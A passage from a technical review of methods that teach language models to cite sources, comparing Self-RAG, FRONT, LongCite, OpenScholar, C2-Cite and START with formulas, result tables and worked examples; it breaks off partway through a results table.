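usefulness = P(5) + 0.5 × P(4) − 0.5 × P(2) − P(1)

Suppose the question is when Britain recognised American independence. This example uses made-up probabilities and only two passages. The generator gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.4 for retrieval, so the ratio of "yes" to the total is 0.6 and the system searches.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
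|---|---|---|
| Passage | The Treaty of Paris | Peace talks that began in 1782 |
| Sentence | Britain recognised American independence in 1783. | Britain recognised American independence in 1782. |
| P(sentence) | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| P(relevant) | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| P(fully), P(partially), P(no support) | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.20, 0.40, 0.40 |
| P(5), P(4), P(3), P(2), P(1) | 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0 |

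The support terms are 0.70 + 0.10 = 0.80 for A and 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40 for B. Usefulness is 0.5 + 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.60 for both. The scores are

A = 0.30 + 0.90 + 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 2.30

B = 0.50 + 0.80 + 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 2.00

A scores higher, although the generator gave B's sentence a higher probability. Without the support term, B would win by 1.60 to 1.50. With the default weights, the three judgements can add up to 2.5 points and the sentence's probability at most 1, so the choice depends mostly on the reflection tokens.

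The system keeps the two best candidates, adds another sentence to each and returns the best complete answer. A developer can change the weights without retraining the model, or add a rule that discards any candidate with a "no support" token.

### What Self-RAG achieved

Asai and colleagues tested Self-RAG on six tasks, three of which appear in the table. The PopQA questions are about obscure people and things, and the PubHealth task is to judge whether health claims are true. All the systems in the table received retrieved passages, and all figures are percentages.

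| System | PopQA accuracy | PubHealth accuracy | ASQA answer correctness | ASQA citation precision | ASQA citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RAG 7B | 54.9 | 72.4 | 30.0 | 66.9 | 67.8 |
| Self-RAG 13B | 55.8 | 74.5 | 31.7 | 70.3 | 71.3 |
| Llama-2-7B, tuned on the same answers without passages or tokens | 48.7 | 64.3 | 31.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| Llama-2-chat 13B | 51.8 | 52.1 | 32.8 | 19.8 | 36.1 |
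| ChatGPT | 50.8 | 54.7 | 40.7 | 65.1 | 76.6 |

The larger Self-RAG model cited more precisely than ChatGPT, but its citation recall was about five points lower and its answers contained fewer of the expected facts. It also scored lower on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, with 69.3% compared with 74.3% for ChatGPT without retrieval.

Asai and colleagues compared Self-RAG with the Llama-2-7B model in the third row to show that the training answers alone don't explain the gains. This is a weak comparison for citations, because that model wasn't trained to cite. A model trained on ordinary cited answers, without reflection tokens, would have been a better baseline.

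There is stronger evidence that Self-RAG relies on its passages. When it answered PopQA and TriviaQA questions correctly, the answer was missing from the retrieved passages only 2% of the time. For the other models compared, the figure was 15% to 20%, so they answered from memory more often.

The team also removed parts of the method one at a time, using versions trained on 50,000 examples. Switching off retrieval when the model answers lowered accuracy on PopQA by 20.8 points. Training without the critic, on answers that always came with the top passage and had no reflection tokens, lowered it by only 2.9 points. Answering a PopQA question takes a short fact about an obscure subject, so finding the right passage matters far more than judging it. On a sample of 150 ASQA questions, removing the support term from the score and always using the top passage each hurt performance.

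Raising the weight on the support term improved citation precision on ASQA but made the text less fluent, because longer and more fluent answers tend to include more claims that their sources don't fully support. The effect of the retrieval threshold varies by task. According to the project page for *Self-RAG*, retrieving less often caused a relative performance drop of 40% on PopQA but only 2% on PubHealth.

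### Predicting a verdict and being supported

A model can learn to predict the critic's verdict without learning to write supported sentences. For a sentence y written from passage d, with support token r, the training objective splits into two parts:

log P(y, r | x, d) = log P(y | x, d) + log P(r | x, d, y)

The first part rewards the model for reproducing the sentence in the corpus, whether or not the passage supports it. The second rewards it for predicting the critic's label for that sentence. A model could predict every label correctly and still write many unsupported sentences, each marked "no support".

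Self-RAG learns to write supported sentences indirectly. Where the critic found a passage supporting a training sentence, the pipeline usually placed such a passage before the sentence, so the model learned to draw on the preceding passage. The support token comes after its sentence, so it can't influence that sentence. It only helps rank the candidates, and if all five are unsupported, Self-RAG still picks one unless the hard rule is on.

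In one example, Self-RAG wrote that Rory Tapner had served as chief executive of the bank Coutts since 2010. According to the passage, he had stepped down in 2015, and the model correctly marked its own sentence as contradictory. With the hard rule on, the system would have discarded the sentence.

The ranking also depends on how accurate the verdicts are. They are predictions of the critic's labels, which are themselves predictions of GPT-4's. Asai and colleagues checked 20 of GPT-4's labels of each kind and agreed with 18 of the 20 support labels (90%). With so few examples, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. If the critic's errors are independent of GPT-4's, a critic that matches GPT-4 93.5% of the time would match people on about 84% of support judgements.

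### Errors that GPT-4's labels can pass on

Random errors in the labels tend to cancel out over thousands of examples, but the critic learns a consistent error as if it were a rule. The instructions for the support labels contain an error of this kind. They reserve "fully supported" for sentences nearly identical to part of the evidence, and they include one worked example, about word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. The example sentence says embeddings are useful for tasks including text classification and understanding synonyms. The evidence mentions neither, yet the example is marked "fully supported". Under ALCE's rule, the same sentence would score 0 for recall.

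This example could teach GPT-4 to accept a list when the source supports only some of its items. The human assessors who checked the labels would probably have missed the problem, because they worked from the same instruction and example.

The critic's labels in the training data are similarly lenient. One answer about delegating work includes a guest list, invitations and a venue among a manager's tasks. The inserted passage defines delegation but mentions none of these, yet the critic labelled the sentence "partially supported".

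Self-RAG's own answers contain more serious errors. When asked who wrote *The Lie*, it named Sam Harris and marked the sentence "fully supported" by a passage about his book *Lying*. The human annotators judged both the relevance token and the support token to be wrong. In another answer, it claimed that Constantine's adoption of Sunday as a day of rest made it the seventh day of the week. The quoted part of the source mentions the adoption but not Sunday's position in the week, and the model still marked the claim "fully supported". These examples don't show whether GPT-4, the critic or the generator introduced the error.

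Some sentences get no support token. In a biography of the film director Sergei Bodrov, the first sentence was correctly marked as supported. The next two, on his birth in Moscow and his presidency of a producers' guild, continued with the same passage and had no support token, although the passage contained neither fact. The annotators still counted the tokens as correct because the only support token was for the first sentence.

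### How Self-RAG did in later tests

Huang and colleagues made the comparison missing from the original study in their work on FRONT, which trains on cited answers written by ChatGPT. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on their nearly 8,000 filtered answers, without reflection tokens, and tested it alongside Self-RAG 7B. The table gives results as percentages, and for QAMPARI, correctness is the share of listed items that are right.

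| Test set | Self-RAG, correctness | Self-RAG, citation F1 | Plain fine-tuning, correctness | Plain fine-tuning, citation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 30.0 | 67.4 | 40.3 | 65.6 |
| ELI5 | 6.9 | 26.5 | 9.6 | 41.2 |
| QAMPARI | 2.0 | 13.5 | 21.1 | 21.4 |

On ASQA, the plainly fine-tuned model nearly matched Self-RAG's citations, and its answers contained about ten points more of the expected facts. On the other two datasets, it was clearly better on both measures. These results show that a much smaller set of good cited answers can teach citation at least as well. They don't prove that reflection tokens are useless, since the two models also trained on different answers.

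Self-RAG's QAMPARI result is especially poor. Llama-2-7B, with no fine-tuning and a few worked examples in the prompt, reached 11.3% on the same measure of correctness. QAMPARI answers are bare lists of names, and nothing in Self-RAG's training focused on that format, which may explain much of the failure. Self-RAG did well on ASQA partly because some of its training examples came from that dataset.

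In the START paper, Huang and colleagues had people rate statements from 30 Self-RAG answers. The raters found 45.7% fully supported, 27.5% partially supported and 26.8% unsupported, compared with 68.5% fully supported for ChatGPT. Self-RAG's citation recall on ASQA is about 70%, but the rated answers came in equal numbers from ASQA, ELI5 and StrategyQA, and its automatic recall across the three averages about 41%. The automatic scores and human ratings thus roughly agree that Self-RAG cites well on ASQA and badly on the other two. How badly is less certain, because the FRONT paper reports a citation F1 of 34.7% for the 13B model on ELI5, while the START paper reports 21.6%.

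### What has followed

Reflection tokens are still used, but the 2023 Self-RAG model remains the usual example of them. *Bridging the Long-Tail Gap* (2026), a study of how to fill in missing facts about obscure subjects, uses the original Self-RAG 7B as a strong baseline. It describes the model as trained partly with reinforcement learning, but Asai and colleagues used only the ordinary next-token objective and considered its lower training cost an advantage.

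*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) covers both Self-RAG and Corrective RAG (CRAG). In CRAG, a separate evaluator grades each retrieved document as correct, ambiguous or incorrect. If no document is correct, the system searches the web. If some are correct, it removes their irrelevant sentences and the model answers from the rest. CRAG grades documents before the model writes anything, so it can't catch a sentence that misreports a good source. Researchers in 2025 also trained separate critics to classify errors in detail and used the results to decide how to correct them.

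Other systems express the judgement in ordinary text. AGREE's list of unsupported sentences was an early example, and the Greek system's refusals are a recent one. FRONT has the model copy out supporting quotations before it answers.

A reflection token takes one step to generate, so it is faster to produce than a written judgement. Its probability also goes directly into the score that ranks the candidates, whereas a written judgement must first be converted into a number. Asai and colleagues didn't compare the two forms, and the later tests of Self-RAG changed the training answers as well as the format, so those tests don't show which form judges sources better.

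Written reasons don't prevent mistakes either. The explanation in the word-embedding example is wrong, because the evidence doesn't mention all the applications in the sentence. But a reader can find the error by comparing the explanation with the evidence, while the label "fully supported" doesn't show which part to check.

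## How do stronger models teach smaller ones to cite exact passages?

A label such as "fully supported" means that a passage backs a sentence, but the reader must still find the supporting words. A quotation, or a citation to one sentence, shows the reader where they are. Small models rarely cite this precisely from a prompt alone, so several groups have taught them to by distillation from a stronger model.

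### Why exact passages are harder to cite

A model answering an ALCE question chooses among a handful of 100-word passages, but a long document offers far more choices. *LongCite* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) used documents of up to 128,000 tokens. The researchers, from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, found that OpenAI's GPT-4o cited about 220 tokens at a time, or about six sentences. At roughly 37 tokens per sentence, the longest documents hold about 3,500 sentences, and the model has to find the one or two that matter and write their numbers correctly.

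The stronger model must also judge how much to cite. A citation of six sentences makes the reader search for the relevant one, while a single sentence may not make sense on its own. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4o generally graded citations more harshly than they did. They attributed this to cited sentences with phrases such as "he" or "our method", whose meaning depended on text outside the citation.

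Small models of 2024 were bad at citing exact passages when given only a prompt and one worked example. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored a citation F1 of 19.7% on the group's benchmark, compared with 65.6% for GPT-4o. The small models often wrote citations in the wrong format, found no evidence, or cited text that supported only part of the statement.

### FRONT: quote first, answer second

Huang and colleagues used quotations to make FRONT's citations more exact. They first had ChatGPT write ordinary cited answers, each from five reranked documents. Filtering left 5,667 of the 7,725 questions that needed a long answer and 2,431 of the 4,000 that needed a short one, or 69% overall.

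ChatGPT labelled the uninformative answers for removal, but the filter for poorly supported ones relied on human judgements. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 8,834 human judgements of citations from AI search engines, in which people had marked 73% of the statements as fully supported, 18% as partially supported and 10% as unsupported. The resulting classifier scores each statement 1, 0.5 or 0, and the pipeline discards an answer whose average is below 0.8. The team chose that threshold after labelling 100 examples by hand. An answer with an unsupported statement can still stay in the training set, because four fully supported statements and one unsupported one average exactly 0.8.

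The surviving answers cited whole documents, so the team had ChatGPT go back to each cited document and extract the segment that supported the statement. They then put these quotations before the answer in the training text. For the question about American independence, an invented example of the student's output might be:

> Evidence: Passage 1, "declared independence in July 1776". Passage 3, "signed in September 1783".
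>
> Answer: The American colonies declared independence in July 1776 [1]. Britain recognised their independence in the Treaty of Paris, signed in September 1783 [3].

The student learns to write the whole text through ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Because it predicts each word from the words before it, the quotations it writes influence the answer that follows. In one test, Huang and colleagues had ChatGPT choose the quotations and trained a separate model to answer from them. That model cited less well on ELI5 than the one that chose its own quotations.

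After this stage, the student's answers sometimes didn't match the passages it had quoted. The team therefore added a round of DPO, using pairs of answers that followed the same ChatGPT quotations. ChatGPT wrote the better answer in each pair, and a small model, such as Llama-2-7B, wrote the worse one after being prompted with a few examples. No person or checker compared the two, because the team assumed that the weaker model's answer would be worse. This assumption was usually safe for citations, since prompted Llama-2-7B had a citation F1 of only 17.6% on ASQA. But the two models' answers also differ in vocabulary and length, and DPO rewards any difference that separates the better answers from the worse ones.

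Using the same quotations in both answers also limits what this round can teach. The probability of a full output splits into two parts:

log P(quotations, answer) = log P(quotations) + log P(answer | quotations)

The DPO loss depends on the difference between the scores of the two outputs. Both outputs begin with the same quotations, so that part of the score cancels, and only the probability of each answer given the quotations remains. The round therefore trains the student to write an answer that fits its quotations, but it gives no direct signal about which quotations to choose.

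The table compares the 7-billion-parameter student at each stage with prompted ChatGPT. All figures are percentages. Correctness on QAMPARI here means the share of the known list that the answer includes, with five correct items counting as 100%.

| | Plain fine-tuning | Quotations first | Quotations and DPO (FRONT) | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA, citation F1 | 65.6 | 67.4 | 73.6 | 71.2 |
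| ELI5, citation F1 | 41.2 | 46.2 | 56.9 | 48.2 |
| QAMPARI, citation F1 | 21.4 | 22.5 | 24.8 | 20.4 |
| ASQA, correctness | 40.3 | 39.0 | 40.8 | 40.4 |
| ELI5, correctness | 9.6 | 10.0 | 9.2 | 12.5 |
| QAMPARI, correctness | 12.9 | 12.2 | 11.5 | 20.3 |

FRONT cited better than both plain fine-tuning on the same questions and the ChatGPT model that wrote its training answers. The TRUE checker, which had no part in filtering the data, scored these results. About two-thirds to three-quarters of the gain over plain fine-tuning came with the DPO round. The team didn't test DPO on answers without quotations, so it is unclear how much of that gain depends on the quotations. FRONT's correctness, however, was within about a point and a half of plain fine-tuning's on every test set, and well below ChatGPT's on ELI5 and QAMPARI.

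Four annotators then checked whether each quotation was authentic, meaning that it came from the document with the cited number. ChatGPT's quotations in the training data were authentic 93% of the time, and the student's were authentic 94% of the time on ASQA, 92% on ELI5 and 86% on QAMPARI. The annotators also rated how much the quotations helped to answer the question, and gave the student's 3.6 to 4.0 out of 5. They did not time anyone checking an answer, so there is little direct evidence for the team's claim that the quotations help users verify answers.

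### LongCite: adding the citations after the answer

FRONT's student model can misquote because it copies its evidence word by word. The LongCite models write only sentence numbers, and the text the reader sees comes from the document. The models can still cite the wrong sentence, but they can't invent a quotation.

Zhang and colleagues call their data pipeline Coarse to Fine. Its teacher, Zhipu AI's GLM-4, works through each document in steps:

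1. GLM-4 reads the document, writes a question about it and answers the question without citations. The instructions vary the type of question, from summaries to questions that need several steps of reasoning.
2. The pipeline cuts the document into chunks of 128 tokens and uses each sentence of the answer to search for related chunks. It gathers about 40 in total, so an answer of eight sentences gets about five chunks per sentence. GLM-4 then divides the answer into statements and cites chunks for each one.
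3. Chunks often begin or end in the middle of a sentence, so the pipeline joins each cited chunk to its neighbours and numbers the complete sentences. GLM-4 picks out the supporting ones as a range, such as sentences 6 to 8, or reports that it found no support.
4. The pipeline discards an answer if fewer than 20% of its statements have citations.

The team ran this on about 50,000 documents, mostly in English and Chinese, and kept 44,600 examples. The last step is much weaker than FRONT's filter because it counts citations without checking whether they support the claims. Even so, training one student without this step lowered its citation precision from 78.1% to 71.2% on 50 real user queries, though recall hardly changed.

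Adding citations after the answer is written avoids making the answer worse. The team tested several ways of getting cited answers from GLM-4 on their benchmark. Citation F1 was highest, at 79.1%, when GLM-4 saw only the sentences that a search had retrieved for the question, but its answers were only 79% as correct as those it wrote from the whole document without citing. Coarse to Fine, which adds the citations last, had a citation F1 of 65.8% and left the answers unchanged. Training data made with the method that had the highest citation F1 would have contained worse answers.

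The form of the citations also affects how well a student learns. An alternative method that retrieved single sentences instead of chunks scored nearly as well as Coarse to Fine on the benchmark, with a citation F1 of 62.8%. But a student trained on its output reached only 50.1% on the 50 user queries, compared with 63.6% for the student trained on Coarse to Fine data. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to scattered citation numbers, such as sentences 3, 7 and 15, which they believe are harder to learn than continuous ranges.

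### What LongCite achieved

The group's benchmark, LongBench-Cite, has 1,000 questions on long documents in English and Chinese. GPT-4o judges answer correctness and citation quality. A statement with partial support gets half a point for recall, and sentences that only introduce or summarise need no citation. A citation counts as precise if it supports at least part of its statement. These rules are more lenient than ALCE's, so the scores aren't comparable with those for FRONT.

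The benchmark also records the average length of a citation, because a model can raise its score by citing more text. On summaries of government reports, GLM-4 had a higher citation F1 than the trained students. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to GLM-4's longer citations, which averaged 188 tokens on these summaries, compared with 86 for their 9-billion-parameter student.

The table gives overall averages, in percent except for length. For each of the two LongCite models, the figure for correctness without citing comes from a counterpart that the team trained on the same questions and answers with the citations removed.

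| Model | Correctness without citing | Correctness while citing | Citation F1 | Citation length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 78.2 | 69.4 | 65.6 | 220 |
| GLM-4, prompted | 77.2 | 73.7 | 65.4 | 169 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, prompted | 60.2 | 52.1 | 19.7 | 100 |
| GLM-4-9B-chat, prompted | 70.8 | 62.3 | 27.2 | 96 |
| LongCite-8B (from Llama-3.1-8B) | 67.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 85 |
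| LongCite-9B (from GLM-4-9B) | 65.6 | 70.4 | 69.2 | 91 |

All four prompted models gave worse answers when they also had to cite. The two student models gave better answers than their counterparts, by 7% and 9% in relative terms. The paper's text gives gains of 16% and 28%, but those figures match only the results on government reports.

Zhang and colleagues compared some of the answers by hand to find out why. The citing students were better at locating evidence, made up less, and drew on the whole document, whereas the twins relied heavily on its beginning. The team suggests that the sentence numbers in an unfinished answer show the model which parts of the document it has already covered. This is plausible, but it rests on a few cases and the team didn't test it further. Although the citing students were more correct than their twins, LongCite-9B was no more correct than GLM-4-9B-chat,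 Zhipu AI's own tuned version of the same model, when that model answered without citing.

Human ratings support the citation scores. The team graded 150 answers to the 50 user queries and measured a citation F1 of 82.6% for LongCite-8B and 75.8% for LongCite-9B, compared with 60.2% for prompted GLM-4.

### OpenScholar: training on revised answers

Scientific questions often need evidence from several papers, and good training examples are scarce. Asai, He and colleagues (2024) used Llama 3.1 70B to write training examples for *OpenScholar*. OpenScholar cites passages of about 250 words, so its citations are less exact than LongCite's, but its teacher model revises each answer before the student trains on it.

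The team picked 10,000 papers published after 2017 and had the teacher write literature-review questions from their abstracts. A search over 45 million open-access papers supplied the passages. The teacher wrote a draft with citations, then up to three sentences of feedback, such as a request to add results from other kinds of task. It revised the draft to address each point, searching again if information was missing. Finally, it added citations to claims that lacked them.

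The same 70B model then filtered the results. It first compared the final answer with the draft and kept the better one. About 20% of the time this was the draft, because the revisions had made the answer repetitive or changed too much. It then gave the chosen answer two scores from 1 to 5, one for organisation and one for factual precision and citation accuracy together. Only answers that scored at least 4.5 on both went into the training set.

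The teacher therefore wrote, critiqued and judged the data, and nothing in the process would catch a mistake that it consistently failed to notice. Asai and colleagues were aware of this kind of problem and refused to use model-written reference answers in their benchmark, partly because these can favour models from the same family. One of their examples of a realistic expert question is whether GPT-4o can filter data that it wrote.

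The student, Llama 3.1 8B, learned to write final answers, give feedback on drafts and revise drafts using that feedback. Examples of these tasks were part of a mixture of 130,135 training examples, half from science and half general instructions. The table gives citation F1, in percent, on four sets of questions that need several papers to answer.

| Question set | Untrained 8B model with retrieved passages | Trained 8B model in the full system | 70B model in the full system |
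|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 26.1 | 47.9 | 45.9 |
| Several sciences | 25.3 | 42.8 | 54.7 |
| Biomedicine | 38.0 | 50.8 | 55.9 |
| Neuroscience | 36.8 | 56.8 | 63.1 |

Most of the student's gain came from the system around it. In computer science, the untrained 8B model reached a citation F1 of 42.3% when it used the full system, with its reranking, feedback and citation check. Training raised citation F1 by 5.6 points and correctness from 49.4% to 51.3%. Removing the reranker lowered the trained model's citation F1 by almost 20 points.

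Training clearly helped when the team gave the models more passages, though the averages don't show this. As the number of passages grew, the untrained model's citation F1 fell as low as 10%, while the trained model's stayed at around 40%. The trained model also no longer needed the feedback step. Without it, its citation F1 in computer science was slightly higher, at 50.2%, and its correctness was almost the same. The purpose of training on revised answers was to let the model write a good answer in fewer steps.

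*Nature* published the work in February 2026, according to *Now in Nature* (2026), a notice from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which co-developed the system. The team released the training data along with the model, so others can inspect what the teacher model wrote.

### What the student inherits from its teacher

Students easily pick up the style of their training data. The long answers in FRONT's training set averaged 69 words, and the plainly fine-tuned student wrote 62 words per answer on ASQA, compared with 39 for ChatGPT when prompted. LongCite's two students matched the length of their pipeline's citations just as closely. The pipeline, Coarse to Fine, cited 89 tokens at a time on average, and the students cited 85 and 91.

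Smaller models also pick up narrow habits from stronger ones. Kirouane and Petrocheilos, who distilled citation into a Greek model, found that all the refusals in their training data used one of two stock phrases and that 8.7% of the answers were extremely short. Checking examples one at a time could miss the repeated refusals, because each one is correct and the problem is visible only across the whole set.

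The stronger model's errors reach the smaller one when the filter doesn't test for them. In FRONT, about 7% of the sampled training quotations were not authentic, so the smaller model learned from some invented or misnumbered evidence. A program could have found many of these by searching for each quotation in its document, but Huang and colleagues describe no such check. The search would still miss genuine quotations that don't support the answer, because finding those requires judging what the text means.

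Chen and colleagues also found a use for imperfect examples when they taught models to cite parts of sentences. They used high-scoring machine-written examples in the next round of training and turned low-scoring ones into examples of coarser citation. The low-scoring examples can still be useful because a citation that picks the wrong words may come from the right passage.

A student model can cite better than its teacher. LongCite-8B reached a citation F1 of 72.0%, while the pipeline that wrote its training data scored 65.8%, and FRONT outperformed ChatGPT on all three ALCE test sets. FRONT's student trained first on only ChatGPT's better answers, then also learned from weaker answers. LongCite's pipeline had to find support for an existing answer, whereas its student writes the answer and citations together and can favour statements it can support. Random errors in the training data may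 also partly cancel out.

The students' answers were worse in content than their teachers'. LongCite-8B scored 71.7% for correctness, compared with 77.2% for GLM-4 answering without citations. OpenScholar's student was less accurate than the 70B model at answering yes-or-no biomedical questions and judging scientific claims. Scientists rated the organisation of its answers at 3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.5 for GPT-4o in the same system. AGREE's distilled Llama, trained on text-bison's answers, also cited less well than the tuned text-bison. These students are much smaller than their teachers, so the comparisons don't show how much of the gap comes from the training data and how much from the students' size.

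A stronger teacher doesn't always produce a better student. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), a study of very small models that extract structured information from text, reviews earlier work which found that a teacher's suitability for the task matters more than its benchmark score, and that too large a gap between teacher and student harms the student. The study isn't about citation, but it gives a reason to test several teachers instead of choosing the strongest.

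### C2-Cite: changing the citation symbol

FRONT and LongCite both treat a citation as ordinary text. To the model, "[2]" is a sequence of common symbols whose meaning changes with every question, because passage 2 is a different text each time. In *C2-Cite*, Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue that this weak link between symbol and source makes models misuse citations, and that existing methods depend too much on strong teachers and elaborate pipelines. They still train on model-written data from the SynSciQA datasets, but change how the model represents a citation.

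Language models represent each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. C2-Cite replaces each marker with a single symbol and gives that symbol the average of the embeddings of all the tokens in its document. If document i has N tokens with embeddings e₁ to e_N, then the embedding of its marker is

cᵢ = (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_N) ÷ N

At each step, a small classifier decides whether the next token should be an ordinary word or a citation. If it should be a citation, the model converts its current internal state into a vector z and compares it with the embedding of every document:

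P(cite document i) = exp(cᵢ · z) ÷ Σ exp(cⱼ · z)

In an invented example with two documents and two-number embeddings, let c₁ = (0.9, 0.1), c₂ = (0.2, 0.8) and z = (0.5, 2.0). The dot products with z are 0.65 and 1.70, so the model cites document 2 with a probability of 0.74. The model picks a source by how well the source's content matches what it has just written, instead of predicting a digit.

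Training also pushes the words after a citation to give more attention, or weight, to the citation symbol, with less weight as the distance grows. The full loss combines these parts:

loss = ordinary text loss + 0.2 × citation loss + 0.1 × classifier loss + 0.1 × attention loss

Yu and colleagues tested the method with Llama-3-8B on three versions of the SynSciQA data, from lowest to highest quality. The table gives averages across the three ALCE test sets, in percent.

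| Training data | Citation F1, ordinary fine-tuning | Citation F1, C2-Cite | Correctness, ordinary fine-tuning | Correctness, C2-Cite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynSciQA | 19.7 | 44.8 | 21.3 | 23.9 |
| SynSciQA+ | 25.6 | 46.6 | 21.6 | 23.9 |
| SynSciQA++ | 32.8 | 53.2 | 22.1 | 24.3 |

The new representation raised citation F1 by 20 to 25 points on the same data, while ordinary fine-tuning gained 13 points between the worst and best datasets. The method reduces the need for good training data, but C2-Cite still had to train on the best data to beat FRONT, which scored 50.3% with the same base model. It then led FRONT by 2.9 points for citations and 3.6 for correctness.

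The averaged embeddings account for most of the improvement. Replacing them with ordinary ones lowered citation F1 on ASQA from 75.3% to 48.8%, close to the 47.1% from ordinary fine-tuning. Removing the attention loss lowered F1 by only about 5 points on ASQA, but by 11 on QAMPARI. C2-Cite also handled more questions per second than FRONT, which writes out its quotations before each answer.

Yu and colleagues found that models given ordinary fine-tuning on SynSciQA++ answered less correctly than models trained on the same data without citations. They suggest that the citation markers disrupt the writing patterns a model learned earlier. LongCite's student models, by contrast, answered more correctly when their training data included citations. This may be because LongCite's questions concern long documents, where learning to cite also means learning to search the whole text, while ALCE supplies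 only a few short passages. No experiment has compared the two settings directly.

C2-Cite's citations still point to whole passages, so a reader who wants the exact sentence would need a quotation or a sentence number. Averaging also discards word order, so a passage stating that Britain recognised the United States and one stating that the United States recognised Britain could have almost the same embedding. The model reads both passages in full before it answers, which may help it tell them apart, but the comparison that picks the citation can't distinguish them.

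## What happens when a model is trained repeatedly on its own cited answers?

A model that has learned to cite writes better answers than before, so developers can train it again on those answers, a process called self-improvement. CaLF does this with a small checker and a list of expected facts. START, which Huang and colleagues built on Llama-2-13B, does it without reference answers written by people or by a stronger model. The team measured citations and answer correctness after each of three rounds, so the results show both what improved and what got worse.

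This kind of training is hard to start because the untrained model gives few answers good enough to train on. When the team had it answer questions, 3.24% of its answers met START's standards. START therefore begins with artificial examples, a stage the team calls a warm-up.

### Building the first examples backwards

START builds its artificial examples in reverse, from the answer to the documents that support it. The team took 5,000 questions from WishQA, a dataset of questions in the style of ELI5, and ran each one through five steps:

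1. Llama-2-13B answers the question from memory, in at most five statements and without citations.
2. It splits the answer into single claims.
3. The pipeline sorts the claims at random into groups.
4. The model writes a document of about 100 words around each group. The pipeline then adds irrelevant documents that the model wrote for other questions.
5. The pipeline goes back to the answer and cites, for each claim, the document that was written around it.

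Suppose the model is asked how the United States became independent and answers in three sentences that the colonies declared independence in 1776, that France recognised the country in 1778 and that Britain did so in 1783. The random grouping might put the 1776 and 1783 claims together and the French claim in its own group. The model then writes one document about the American declaration and the British recognition, and another about the French recognition. The first and last sentences cite document 1, and the middle sentence cites document 2. If a sentence contains two claims from different groups, it gets two citations, which AGREE's one-passage rule does not allow.

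Nothing in these steps checks whether the answer is true. If the model gets a date wrong, it writes a document containing the wrong date, and the citation is still correct. This would do little harm if the model learned only how to cite, but it is also trained on the false sentence.

The citations are also less certain to be correct than the method suggests, because the model may leave a claim out of the document meant to support it. Huang and colleagues checked the data with the TRUE checker and found that 92.3% of the statements were fully supported and 94.1% had no irrelevant citations. If the errors are independent, about a third of the five-statement answers contain at least one statement that is not fully supported.

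Backward construction also works with real documents. In *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* (2025), a method called SynQA selects sentences from an existing text and has a language model write a question and answer that those sentences support. This is easier for the model than the alternative in the same study, which is to find evidence for an existing question and answer. START needs no source texts, but its documents are unusually easy to cite because each one repeats the claims in the answer.

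### Three scores and one reward

The warm-up is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues made two passes over only a fifth of the 5,000 examples, because a model that fits them too closely would write less varied answers later. In each later round, the warmed-up model first writes several answers to every question, using the documents from the artificial data. START then scores each answer in three ways.

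Support is the answer's citation recall, as measured by the TRUE checker. Coverage is the share of claims in the warm-up answer that also appear in the new answer, again according to an entailment check. Robustness is meant to measure whether irrelevant documents affect the answer, and compares two probabilities under the model:

robustness = P(answer | question, relevant documents) ÷ P(answer | question, all documents)

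The three scores combine into one reward:

reward = coverage ÷ robustness, if support = 1

reward = 0, if support < 1

The support condition is much stricter than FRONT's filter, which can keep an answer in which one statement in five is unsupported. START also requires coverage of at least 0.8. The answer with the highest reward becomes a training example, and the model trains on these examples for three passes.

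The same answers then supply pairs for DPO. In every pair, the better answer is the one with the highest reward. Some of the worse answers have good support but leave out much of the content, and others cover the content but have poor support, so each kind of pair trains the model on one of these two qualities. Huang and colleagues made no pairs for robustness because they judged the model robust enough after fine-tuning, though they report no separate test of this.

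### When the robustness ratio falls below 1

Huang and colleagues write that a ratio closer to 1 means that irrelevant documents disturb the answer less, which is a fair reading. But the reward doesn't favour values close to 1, because it divides by the ratio and so keeps rising as the ratio falls.

A ratio above 1 means that the irrelevant documents made the answer less probable, so dividing by it lowers the reward as intended. A ratio below 1 means that the documents made the answer more probable, for example because the answer draws on one of them, so dividing by it raises the reward. The numbers below are invented.

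| Answer | Support | Coverage | Robustness ratio | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers every claim, unaffected by irrelevant documents | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Covers every claim, but irrelevant documents made it less probable | 1 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 0.8 |
| Covers 80% of the claims and adds a sentence from an irrelevant document | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2.0 |

The last answer is selected, even though irrelevant documents influenced it most. It meets the support condition because the added sentence correctly cites the irrelevant document.

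Such cases shouldn't be rare. If the model writes its answers with all the documents in the input, as the method implies, those answers are on average at least as probable with all the documents as with only some of them, so the average logarithm of the ratio can't be above zero. The ratio can also outweigh coverage. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a difference of 1% per token in a 100-token answer changes the ratio by a factor of about 2.7, while coverage varies only between 0.8 and 1 among the answers that qualify.

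Multiplying coverage by the ratio or its inverse, whichever is smaller, would make the reward match the description and give the three answers rewards of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.32. The team's code may already differ from the printed formula. If it doesn't, the damage is limited, because the reward only ranks answers that have already passed the support condition. But none of the experiments removes the robustness term, so how much it helps or hurts is unknown.

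### What improved over three rounds

The table gives the results for Llama-2-13B with a prompt and two worked examples, after the warm-up, and after each round. All figures are percentages.

| | ASQA, correctness | ASQA, citation F1 | ELI5, correctness | ELI5, citation F1 | StrategyQA, correctness | StrategyQA, citation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 35.2 | 38.9 | 13.4 | 16.5 | 65.6 | 25.4 |
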